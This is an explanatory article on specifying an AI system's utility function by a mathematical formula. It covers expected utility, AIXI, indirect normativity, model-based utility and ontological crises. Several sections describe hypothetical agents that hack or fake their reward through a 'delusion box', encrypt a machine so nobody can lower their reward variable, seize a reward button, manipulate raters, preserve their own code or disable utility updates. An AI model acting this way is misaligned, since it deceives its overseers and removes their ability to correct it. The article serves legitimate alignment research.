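# Specifying an AI system's utility function from a mathematical expression

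## Utility functions, and what it means to define one by a formula

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe how a person with consistent preferences chooses under uncertainty. Researchers in artificial intelligence also use them to set goals. A designer writes down a utility function and builds a machine that takes whichever action has the highest expected utility. Writing the function is easy for a chess program, where 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss covers everything that matters, but it is hard for a system that acts in the world at large. Several researchers have tried to write the function for such a system as an exact mathematical expression whose value would reflect what people want, even where nobody can say in advance what that is.

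### Preferences and expected utility

Decision theory splits a choice into acts, which are up to the agent, states of the world, which are not, and the outcomes that acts and states produce together. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* concerns a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Each act amounts to a gamble. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it gives 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, weighted by their probabilities:

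EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

If we change the three utilities to 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella is now the better choice. Taking it scores 4, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The choice changes because the middle outcome was halfway between the worst and the best, and is now only a third of the way up. Expected utility theory therefore needs more than a ranking of outcomes, but it does not need an absolute scale. Adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

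Expected utility depends on the spacing between utilities as well as their order. In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that choices reveal only a ranking, which would have left expected utility without a foundation. The philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices between gambles reveal more, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out their procedure, which starts by assigning utilities 0 and 1 to two rewards, a and b, where b is better. To place a reward c that lies between them, we offer the agent either c for certain or a coin toss between a and b. If the agent is indifferent, c has utility ½. If the agent is indifferent only when the chance of b drops to one in five, c has utility ⅕. A reward better than both has a utility above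 1. For example, if the agent is indifferent between b for certain and an even chance of a or c, then c has utility 2.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern identified the conditions that preferences must meet for this procedure to work. Given any two options, the agent must prefer one or be indifferent between them (completeness). Preferences must not run in a circle (transitivity). A traveller who prefers Rome to the mountains, home to Rome and the mountains to home has no utility function, because no three numbers can each be greater than the next in a circle. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be better than B and another must be worse (continuity). This rules out goods so precious that no risk to them is ever worth taking. Replacing one prize in a gamble with a prize at least as good must never make the gamble worse (independence). Only the overall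 probabilities of the prizes may matter, not the number of stages in the lottery (reduction). The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when the agent ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The theorem gives a machine's designer the format of a goal but not its content. If the right preferences about the future satisfy the theorem's conditions, which some philosophers doubt, then some utility function captures them. But constructing that function requires answering questions about gambles between all the prizes, and nobody can answer such questions about whole futures of the world. A designer therefore has to write the function first and accept whatever preferences follow from it. The theorem also doesn't justify adding up the utilities of different people. Each person's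 zero and unit are arbitrary, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody may assume that 10 on Alice's scale equals 10 on Bob's.

### Three objects under one name

Researchers apply the term "utility function" to three different kinds of object, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

A utility function is usually a function of the state of the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, by Muehlhauser and Helm, uses the term this way when it describes an AI goal system whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs". For example, U(w) could be the number of people free of malaria in world w at the end of 2050. The input is a complete description of a world, which no agent ever has, so the agent must estimate the number from the evidence it has. Abram Demski's essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against this view of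 utility.

In the mathematical theory of agents, the input to a utility function is often the agent's own history. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) starts from a framework in which an agent alternates between sending actions to its environment and receiving observations from it. A history h is the finite sequence a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on up to the present, and the function u assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. For a reinforcement-learning agent, each observation includes a reward, and u(h) is the latest reward. If the rewards so far are 1, 0 and 1, then u(h) = 1. The agent can always evaluate this function because it has a record of the whole input. But very different worlds can produce the same history, just as a smoke detector with a failed sensor gives the same reading in a safe kitchen and a burning one.

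The remaining kind of object takes no input. For example, a program that adds up the first thousand decimal digits of π and divides the total by 9,000 returns the same number between 0 and 1 on every run, whatever happens in the world. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines utility by a far more elaborate program of this type, in which a simulated person reflects at length and then settles on a number. In an online discussion of the idea, *formalizing value extrapolation*, one participant described such a utility function as "a parameterless definition of a single number". Another remarked that outsiders would expect a mapping from world states and suggested the term "utility value" instead. A machine that tries to raise a number already fixed by its definition sounds paradoxical, so the proposal needs an unusual account of what it means to choose an action.

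### Defining a number and computing it

Let n be the number of primes below 2^(2^100). This defines n exactly, and a few lines of code that test every candidate in turn would eventually find it. But nobody will ever run that program to the end. The answer has about 3.8 × 10²⁹ decimal digits, and a printer that produced a billion billion digits per second would need some 12,000 years just to write them down.

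Even so, people know a good deal about n. The prime number theorem implies that roughly one in 8.8 × 10²⁹ numbers of that size is prime, which gives an estimate of n with a small relative error. Anyone can also be certain that n exceeds the number of perfect squares below the same bound. But no feasible method determines whether n is odd or even, so a sensible bettor would give each answer a probability of one half. An agent could therefore make some decisions that depend on n with full confidence but would have to treat n as uncertain in others, even though the definition fixes its value exactly.

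Proposals for defining utility by a formula rely heavily on this gap between defining a quantity and computing it. A participant in *formalizing value extrapolation* argued that an AI told to follow the output of some enormous program would not need to run it, only to reason about what it would probably output. How much such reasoning can achieve is an open question. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that perfectly rational agents, which maximise expected utility at every instant, do not exist outside trivial environments, because computing a choice takes time. A program that eventually reaches the right choice may also be useless, as in their example of a chess program that picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They propose to judge a program by how well it does with the computing resources it has. Defining utility by a formula does not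 by itself make a program do well by this standard.

Several of the formulas also measure the simplicity of a hypothesis by program length. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that follows a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a suitable program, which is a string of bits. Hibbard, following the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, treats each program q as a hypothesis about the agent's environment. The program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. The universal prior is a probability distribution over programs that gives q the weight 2^(−|q|), where |q| is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight.

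Weights can serve as probabilities only if their total does not exceed 1. The machine therefore accepts only a set of programs in which no program is the beginning of another. The four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, and their weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ add up to 1. As observations arrive, the agent discards every program that fails to reproduce them and rescales the weights of the rest. Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter one has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. (In practice infinitely many programs remain, but the very long ones have little weight.) The length of the shortest remaining program is the history's Kolmogorov complexity. It depends somewhat on the choice of universal machine, but for any two machines it differs by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program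 that translates between them.

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, predicts with the universal prior and maximises expected reward. Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal and that no program can compute it. A large enough computer would find n in the primes example, but no computer can evaluate the universal prior exactly. Doing so would require knowing what every program outputs, and no general method can determine even whether an arbitrary program will ever finish.

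### Why anyone would define values indirectly

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explains what goes wrong when a programmer takes the obvious approach to writing a powerful machine's utility function, which is to list what matters. Suppose that human values were a sum of components, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) and so on, up to perhaps U₂₄₅(x). (Yudkowsky adds that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, so the supposition is already generous.) A programmer who writes down ten principles produces at best rough copies of the first ten components, with some errors. The larger problem is that the other 235 have no weight in the machine's choices, so the machine will give up any amount of them for a slight gain on the ten. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that keeps people from harm at the expense of their liberty. A human student who hears the same ten principles fills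 the gaps using the emotional make-up that humans share, which a machine built from scratch lacks.

A longer list would help only if someone knew what to put on it. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that people may not know what they truly want or what is morally right, in which case any list they wrote today would preserve their present mistakes. His alternative, indirect normativity, is to specify a process for finding out and leave part of the intellectual work to the machine. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Paul Christiano states the idea compactly by defining the utility of a world w as how good he would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. This assigns a number to every world without listing any values. Christiano likewise defines the value of an action as how good the reflecting judge would consider it, so the designer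 need not even decide in advance how to calculate expected utility, since the reflection can cover that as well. In the meantime, Christiano argues, a machine that is unsure of the verdict will act sensibly in light of its uncertainty.

Decision theory offers some support for putting reflection first. The standard theory takes an agent's values as fixed and evaluates the benefit of learning more about the world. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, drop the assumption of fixed values and prove that, under broad conditions, an agent gains expected utility by refining its values before it acts. Their theorem is about agents who refine their own values, so acting on a machine's prediction of how someone else would refine theirs needs a separate defence.

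Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an early and influential scheme of this kind. He explains volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI carry out the volition of humankind, meaning what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes agree. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60%. If the extrapolation proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky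 intended the scheme only as a first step, which people could replace with something else entirely if that were their extrapolated wish.

The 2004 essay contains no formula for this. Yudkowsky calls the procedure that turns facts about Fred's brain into Fred's volition "something complicated", and warns that the name guarantees nothing, because one could give the same name to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Christiano tried to supply the missing mathematics with his 2012 definition. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI, but believed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restrictions.

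Once a proposal is that precise, one can ask whether its number depends on the state of the world, the agent's own records, or nothing outside the definition. One can also ask how the formula refers to real people and things, since mathematics has symbols for primes and programs but none for Fred or his diamond. Hibbard suggests giving the machine descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photographs, to match against structures in its learned model of the world, and concedes that the match may fail. The remaining question is how a machine could act on a number it cannot calculate. Rough knowledge of n is enough to win many bets about primes, but there is no equivalent of the prime number theorem for the verdict a person would reach after centuries of hypothetical reflection, so a machine would need some other source of evidence about that verdict.

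## Utility computed from observations or from a learned model

An agent can always evaluate a utility function defined on its own history, but in 2011 several researchers argued that agents with such functions would interfere with their own observations or rewards. Hibbard replied that a designer can avoid this problem by defining utility on the world model that the agent infers from its history.

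### The agent framework and AIXI

Let ha stand for a history h followed by an action a, and hao for the same history once an observation o has come back. Hibbard defines the value of a history with a pair of formulas:

v(h) = w(k) × u(h) + the largest v(ha) over all actions a

v(ha) = Σ P(o given ha) × v(hao)

Here u(h) is the utility of h, k is the number of steps from the present to h, and w(k) is a weight that usually shrinks as k grows. The upper formula picks the best action, and the lower one averages over the observations that might follow it. The agent works backwards from the end of its planning period to find the value of each action available now, then takes the action with the highest value.

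Suppose an agent has two moves remaining and a choice of two levers. One lever gives a reward of 1 on every press and the other gives nothing, and the agent thinks each lever is equally likely to be the good one. If it presses the left lever and receives 1, it will press left again and receive another 1. If it receives 0, it will switch to the right lever and receive 1. Pressing left first therefore has an expected total reward of ½ × (1 + 1) + ½ × (0 + 1) = 1.5, whereas an agent that ignored its observations could expect only 1. The formulas include the value of what the agent will learn, so nobody has to add a separate instruction to explore.

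AIXI is the special case in which the probabilities come from the universal prior and u(h) is the latest reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines the agent's utility as the sum of its future rewards. A designer who knew how the environment responds to every action could calculate the best policy, and AIXI uses the universal prior in place of that knowledge. Hutter treats reward as a separate input because people will eventually be the machine's environment and will want to decide what counts as good.

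Hutter also constructed AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. By his measure of intelligence, it outperforms every other agent whose program has at most l bits and runs for at most t steps per cycle. Its own computing time is on the order of t × 2^l, so for l = 100 it would need about 10³⁰ times as long as those agents are allowed.

### The delusion box

In AIXI, the designer's wishes reach the agent only as a number in its input. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), consider what happens when the agent can alter that input. They divide the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", a program that can change each observation before it reaches the agent. Each action consists of an act in the inner environment and the code for the box to run. The box leaves observations unchanged until the agent changes the code. It represents any shortcut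 that a real machine might discover, such as reprogramming the hardware that provides its reward.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. An agent that programs the box to report a reward of 1 on every step can expect an average reward of at least

P × 1

because at worst it gets nothing if there is no box. An agent that leaves the box alone can expect at most

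P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

because at best it gets full reward in every world without a box. Using the box is certain to be better once the lower bound for using it exceeds the upper bound for leaving it, which happens when P > 1/(2 − r̄). If honest reward averages 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5 = 2/3. At P = 0.7 the two bounds are 0.7 and 0.65, so the agent uses the box. At P = 0.6 they are 0.6 and 0.7, which leaves the question open. Both bounds lean towards honesty, so the agent might well switch before P reaches 2/3.

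Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be confident that the box exists. They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard points out that the arguments, although formal, are not complete proofs. He also notes that the arguments work for any way of calculating the probabilities, so making the agent a better predictor would not help.

Agents that don't maximise rewards can have the same problem. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent whose utility is 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, with each step of delay halving the value. If honest work takes 10 steps but a faked sequence of 3 observations would satisfy the goal, the agent will use the box once it believes the probability that the box exists is above 2^(3 − 10), or 1 in 128. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly will program the box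 to produce something predictable. The only agent in their comparison that avoids constant use of the box is one that seeks knowledge, because it can learn nothing about the inner environment from output it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. Hibbard objects that this agent's utility function is very specialised and that designers will want machines for many other purposes.

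An agent that has taken over its own reward may still be harmful. It can fake the reward and let every other observation through, so unlike a human drug user, it can still reason and follow events. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program. In the special case they analyse, the ideal reward maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code, because it will receive maximum reward forever unless something changes its program.

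Daniel Dewey raised a related objection to reward maximisers in the same year. According to Hibbard, Dewey argued that such agents will alter their environments to obtain rewards whether or not they achieve what their designers wanted. This can happen even if every sensor works perfectly. If a robot's owner presses a button to reward good work, the robot could seize the button and still receive genuine rewards. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Hutter had already discussed whether AIXI might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. Dewey proposed instead giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions and having it learn from its observations how much weight to give each one.

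One partial remedy keeps the reward but changes how the agent evaluates the future. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (a report they replaced in 2019), Everitt and Hutter (2018) imagine an automated system administrator whose utility function is the sum of its future reward signals, whatever produces them. It finds a variable in memory that always matches its reward, raises it far beyond its normal range, and encrypts the machine so that nobody can lower it again. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the agent should instead simulate each possible future and score it with its present reward function, R. Overwriting the variable then gains it nothing, and neither does replacing R with a more generous function, because its present R still scores the outcome. But R takes observations as input. If a surveillance system is rewarded for low crime and short-circuits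 its cameras, the black pictures show no crime, so R gives them a high score.

### Computing utility from a learned model

Hibbard's proposal addresses the faked observations. He starts from his concern for his dogs, which are out of sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen and believes that they are reasonably happy. He judges their happiness from a mental model of the world that he inferred from past observations, and he would avoid anything that made the model inaccurate. He wants an artificial agent to evaluate outcomes in the same way.

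The agent begins by choosing a model. The candidates are finite programs that make random choices, such as Markov decision processes, which specify the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. Each program q receives the score

P(h given q) × 2^(−|q|)

which is the probability that q would have produced the observed history, multiplied by a prior weight that favours short programs. The agent adopts the program with the highest score. In Hibbard's illustration, a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that imitates a fair coin gives them 0.125, so if it is one bit shorter it wins. After 30 observations of which 24 are 1s, the 0.8 program fits the data some 320 times as well as the coin, and the extra bit no longer matters.

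Next, the agent looks in the chosen model for whatever the designer described. Hibbard mentions a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health among the model's variables. The history does not determine those variables with certainty, because the model makes random choices and some of its internal states are hidden. The utility of a history is therefore an average over the possible sequences z of internal states:

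u(h) = Σ P(z given h and q) × u_q(h, z)

For John Smith, u_q is 1 when he is healthy in z and 0 when he is not, so u(h) is the probability that he is healthy, given everything the agent has done and observed.

A faked observation, such as a forged picture of a healthy man, cannot raise this probability if the model is accurate. The history includes the agent's action of switching the box on, and the agent has learned that observations made through the box carry no information about John Smith. Hibbard stresses that this does not contradict Ring and Orseau, whose arguments concern utility functions of observations alone.

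Hibbard tested the idea on two small environments. The first has three variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true, except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value. The agent can observe s and v but not r, and it can replace both observations with values of its own choosing. Its utility is 1 whenever one of its actions matches r. In the book, Hibbard calculates that the agent matches r on 99% of steps if it keeps observing and on 50% if it keeps replacing its observations. (His equations allow a perfect score for an agent that keeps observing, because r is always the value of s that the agent observed one step earlier. Observing is still the better choice.) The agent therefore does not replace its observations.

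In the other environment, the agent can observe the variable that matters but must predict its value one step ahead. The variable keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. An agent that observes it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and must guess the other, which gives an average utility of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box permanently on, the average falls to 0.5.

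Hibbard offers these as examples and does not prove that a broad class of agents would behave this way. He reasons that agents with model-based utility functions need accurate estimates of the world, so they have to keep observing it. That holds in his examples because the agent earns utility by guessing correctly. With the John Smith function, an observation is valuable only if the agent can use it, for example to call a doctor in time. If no observation could change what the agent does, it would neither gain nor lose utility by blinding itself. Hibbard recognises a similar limit in environments without randomness, where an agent with a perfect model can predict everything and no longer needs to observe. The examples also do not test Dewey's objection, because the agent's actions have no effect on the hidden variables. An agent that could influence r might find it easier to hold r fixed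 than to predict it.

Unlike AIXI, this agent is computable in principle. Hibbard knew of no algorithm for finding the highest-scoring program when he wrote the original paper, but *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (also 2012) supplies one. Some program of length n lists the observations the agent has already received, and so predicts them with probability 1. A longer program has a lower prior weight and cannot fit the data any better, so the agent needs to check only programs of at most n bits. The search is finite but would take far too long for any realistic history, and Hibbard expects practical systems to settle for a good model rather than the best one.

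### Agents that can rewrite their own utility function

An agent that gains nothing from the delusion box might still rewrite its utility function so that the box would satisfy it. Hibbard therefore considers agents that choose, at each step, both an action and the policy they will follow from then on, where a policy is a rule that selects an action for every history. He proves that such an agent will always keep its present policy. The agent evaluates a new policy with its present utility function, so switching could have a higher value only if the new policy did better by that function after some later history. But the present policy already selects the best available action and successor policy after every history, so no alternative can do better.

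The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that it changes policy only for a strict improvement, and that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program. The last assumption is the most doubtful for a physical machine, and Ring and Orseau drop it in the second half of their paper.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives a human parallel. He does not take methamphetamine because he foresees that addiction would end his concern for his health and his wife, and he cares about both now. Everitt and Hutter show that this kind of foresight is necessary. An agent has no incentive to protect its utility function if it expects to follow its current plan even after the function changes, so it must understand that a changed function would lead to different actions.

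The theorem covers every utility function in the framework, including bad ones. A reward maximiser will therefore keep its utility function too, so it will go on valuing reward from a delusion box as highly as any other reward. It also will not protect the part of the machine that calculates the reward, because its utility depends only on the numbers that come out.

Stability also causes a problem for Hibbard's own design. An agent's early model of the world is rough, as is any utility function defined on it, so the designer will want the agent to recalculate the function as the model improves. But an agent that maximises the current function may conclude that it should delete the instruction to recalculate. Hibbard (2015) calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. He argues that updates should be a fixed part of the program rather than actions that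 the agent chooses for their expected utility. Updating is then no longer one of the agent's ordinary decisions, but this does not by itself remove the agent's reason to disable the updates in some other way.

### Finding the designer's words in the model

Unlike a reward, a model-based utility function requires the designer to describe what matters before the agent has learned the model that will contain it. Hibbard distinguishes situations by how much the designer knows in advance. In chess, the designer knows the whole environment and can write both the model and the utility function. In the physical world, the designer knows that there will be people, buildings and crop yields but cannot program a model of them all, so the utility function has to begin as a set of descriptions. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, no model-based utility function is possible. Hibbard doubts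 that reward would do much better there, because relying on it also takes substantial knowledge. The designer must already know that the environment will provide rewards that accurately measure how well the agent is doing.

Hibbard's examples show how easily a description can fail. In the three-variable environment, the designer specifies "the environment variable that is not observed", which picks out r because r is the only variable the agent cannot observe. The phrase would be ambiguous if there were two such variables and would refer to nothing if there were none. An agent that finds no match either fails or keeps exploring to find one. Hibbard expects designers of advanced systems to know enough about the world to write descriptions that work, and he assumes an algorithm for matching those descriptions to the model. But much of the difficulty of referring to real people and things lies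 in that algorithm, and a later model may divide the world into categories that the description does not fit.

A successful match does not protect against errors elsewhere in the model. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. He argues that such an agent has worse problems than self-delusion, but an agent that relies on its model to evaluate outcomes will still misjudge them wherever the model is wrong.

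### Asking modelled people

John Smith's health is a simple target, and a list of such targets would have the gaps that Yudkowsky warned about. Hibbard agrees that people cannot write down their values accurately. He points to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language outperformed programs built on linguists' rules, and suggests that a machine could learn values statistically too. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* contains the first version of his procedure, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, which he first posted in 2014, develops it.

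The procedure has two stages, because a machine needs to be powerful to learn human values but is dangerous if it is powerful before it has learned them. In the learning stage, the system builds a model of the world and takes no actions. Many simpler agents act instead, each conversing with one person, while the learning system observes. Hibbard proves that the learning system will report its model accurately, because it maximises only how well a model explains a history that has already happened, which its report cannot change.

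A separate system then acts, using a utility function computed from the finished model. To evaluate a possible future, it asks each person in the model to rate that future between 0 and 1, and averages the answers. Because the model is random, the same modelled person may give different answers, so the system weights each answer by its probability. For young children, the system asks the modelled parents or guardians. Hibbard sees an advantage over asking real people for their values, since the modelled people can judge an enormous number of specific situations that nobody would think to list.

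In its simplest form, the procedure has people rate a future as they would be in that future, so the system can raise its score by changing them. Suppose a woman today would rate a life of drugged contentment at 0.1, but would rate it at 1 once drugged. The system could then raise its score by drugging her. To prevent this, Hibbard has a model of the present-day woman explore an interactive simulation of the future and rate it, which gives 0.1. His first proposal, in 2001, had no such safeguard. It rewarded machines for signs of human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and he later acknowledged that a machine could satisfy it by altering people to show more of these signs.

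Other details of the formula close similar loopholes. The list of people is fixed at the present, so the system cannot raise the average by creating people who are easy to please. Anyone who is dead in the model stays on the list and counts as 0, so killing discontented people does not raise the average either. Hibbard also applies a function f to each rating. It rises steeply at first and then flattens, which favours people with low ratings. If f(x) is the base-2 logarithm of 1 + x, for example, raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.126 to that person's contribution, while raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.078. He considered maximising the lowest rating instead, but then a single inconsolable person could determine the whole result.

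Hibbard acknowledges that there is no rigorous basis for adding one person's ratings to another's. He defends the rating range of 0 to 1 as a version of "one person, one vote". People's values will also change, and he thinks it would be a catastrophe if machines ran the future according to the values of the past. The system must therefore periodically question a new model, which brings back the conflict between maximising a utility function and replacing it.

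There is no proof that the procedure avoids all unintended behaviour. Hibbard concedes that the modelled people only visualise a future and do not live through it, but he argues that the system would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would rate extinction close to the minimum. That argument depends on the system's predictions, since the modelled people would never rate an extinction that the system failed to foresee. No computer in this universe can evaluate the formula exactly, so a real system would have to sample a few futures and approximate the ratings.

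### General utility functions for AIXI

Hibbard's function uses a model, but it still assigns a number to a history. The original AIXI cannot use this function because it maximises only reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions of histories, with or without rewards, partly for safety reasons. They say AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards the creators chose, and they want a utility function that a user can specify separately.

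Extending AIXI from rewards to a general utility function exposes a problem with its predictions. These combine the predictions of every program of a certain kind, and after a particular history, some of those programs may run forever without producing another observation. No algorithm can identify all the programs that do this, so nobody can remove them all in advance. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. For example, if a hypothesis gives a history probability 0.5 and its two possible continuations 0.2 each, 0.1 is missing. An agent that adds up rewards can count just the ones received so far. A general utility function applies to complete histories, so someone has to decide what utility to assign to the missing 0.1.

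Wyeth and Hutter describe two interpretations of the missing probability. The usual one treats it as the agent's chance of death, so the history ends there and the designer must assign utilities to histories that break off. The other treats it as the agent's ignorance of what comes next, because the hypothesis makes no further predictions. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation. One way to handle this is to consider every way of distributing it and use the one with the lowest expected utility. This pessimistic average is known as a Choquet integral.

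If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the two interpretations give a reward maximiser the same values. The worst possible continuation is an endless run of zeros, which adds as little as death does. The results differ when 0 is not a possible reward, as in an example that Wyeth and Hutter call the "perilous" environment. On each step the agent can take a safe action for a reward of 1, or a risky action for a reward of 2 that has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). Always playing safe is worth

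½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1

Under the risky policy, the agent is still there to collect the reward at step t with probability 2^(−t), so the policy is worth

2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

If the end of the interaction means death, the agent should therefore play safe.

Under the pessimistic version of ignorance, the agent assumes that after the predictions stop it will receive the lowest reward available, which is 1 per step. It therefore expects at least 1 on every step, worth 1 in total. The risky policy adds an extra 1 on each step for which the predictions continue, worth 1/3. The total is 4/3 (Wyeth and Hutter note only that it is greater than 2/3), so the risky policy is now better than the safe one. An agent's willingness to risk its own survival can thus depend on how its designer interprets the point where the predictions stop.

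Under the death interpretation, adding the same constant to every reward can change an agent's choices, because an agent that dies early collects the constant fewer times. This shift ought not to matter, since adding a constant to the utility of every outcome never changes an agent's choices. If we subtract 3 from both rewards in the perilous environment, they become −2 and −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent does better to risk death. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on such suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are negative. They know of no strong argument that a hypothesis tends to stop predicting when the agent is likely to die, but they do not think ignorance alone justifies pessimism either.

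Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step on which it first takes a certain action. Acting on step 10 earns 0.9 and acting on step 100 earns 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing. To exclude such cases, they require the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of a history must determine its utility to any desired precision. They prove that an optimal policy then exists. Under the pessimistic interpretation, if a program can approximate the utility function from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value, then a program can approximate the value of the best policy in the same way. But the program cannot compute how far its estimate is from the true value, so even this ideal agent has no general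 way to know when the estimate is good enough to act on.

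## Keeping a utility function when the model of the world is replaced

A utility function defined over one model's states assigns no number to the states of another. An agent that adopts a better model therefore cannot compare its options until it has translated the function. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines an agent that has a classical model of physics and the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain any atoms.

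A utility function defined over observations would avoid the crisis, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because people care about the environment itself, and an agent may manipulate any signal used to represent it. Hibbard's agent, which matches descriptions to its learned model, has to redo the matching whenever the model changes.

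### Diamonds in a world without basic atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which looks much easier to define than human welfare. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. Suppose programmers who know nothing of nuclear physics build an agent whose model lists every atom, with a number for its type and a list of the atoms bound to it. Carbon is type 6. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms.

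Suppose also that the agent has unlimited computing power and considers every possible universe made of such atoms, but no others. It then sees the results of experiments that depend on quantum physics. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and would go on counting. The agent cannot do this because none of its hypotheses contains protons. Its simplest remaining explanation is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent will try to maximise diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and it is not obvious what it would do as a result.

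When quantum universes are added to the agent's hypotheses, the utility function also has to identify the diamonds in them. Arbital calls this utility rebinding. If the function gave all quantum universes the same constant value, the agent would behave exactly as before, because only the remote possibility of a classical universe would affect its choices. Programmers who know modern physics could face the same problem, since there may be something more basic than quantum fields. An agent might also change its model without discovering new physics, because it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

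Rebinding can involve value judgements too. A carbon-14 atom forms the same bonds as a carbon-12 atom but has two extra neutrons, and the original definition doesn't settle whether it counts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who knows exactly which mental abilities chimpanzees share with humans must still decide how much those abilities matter.

### De Blanc's translation method

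De Blanc proposes a method for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state determines the probability of each observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ has one column per state, which lists the probability of each possible next state. The matrix A lists the probability of each observation in each state. The old model has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models use the same actions and observations.

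The translation is a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state s is then the average of the old utilities:

V(s) = Σ φ(z given s) × U(z)

where z runs over the old states. If φ translates s into an old state worth 1 with probability 0.7 and an old state worth 0 with probability 0.3, then V(s) = 0.7.

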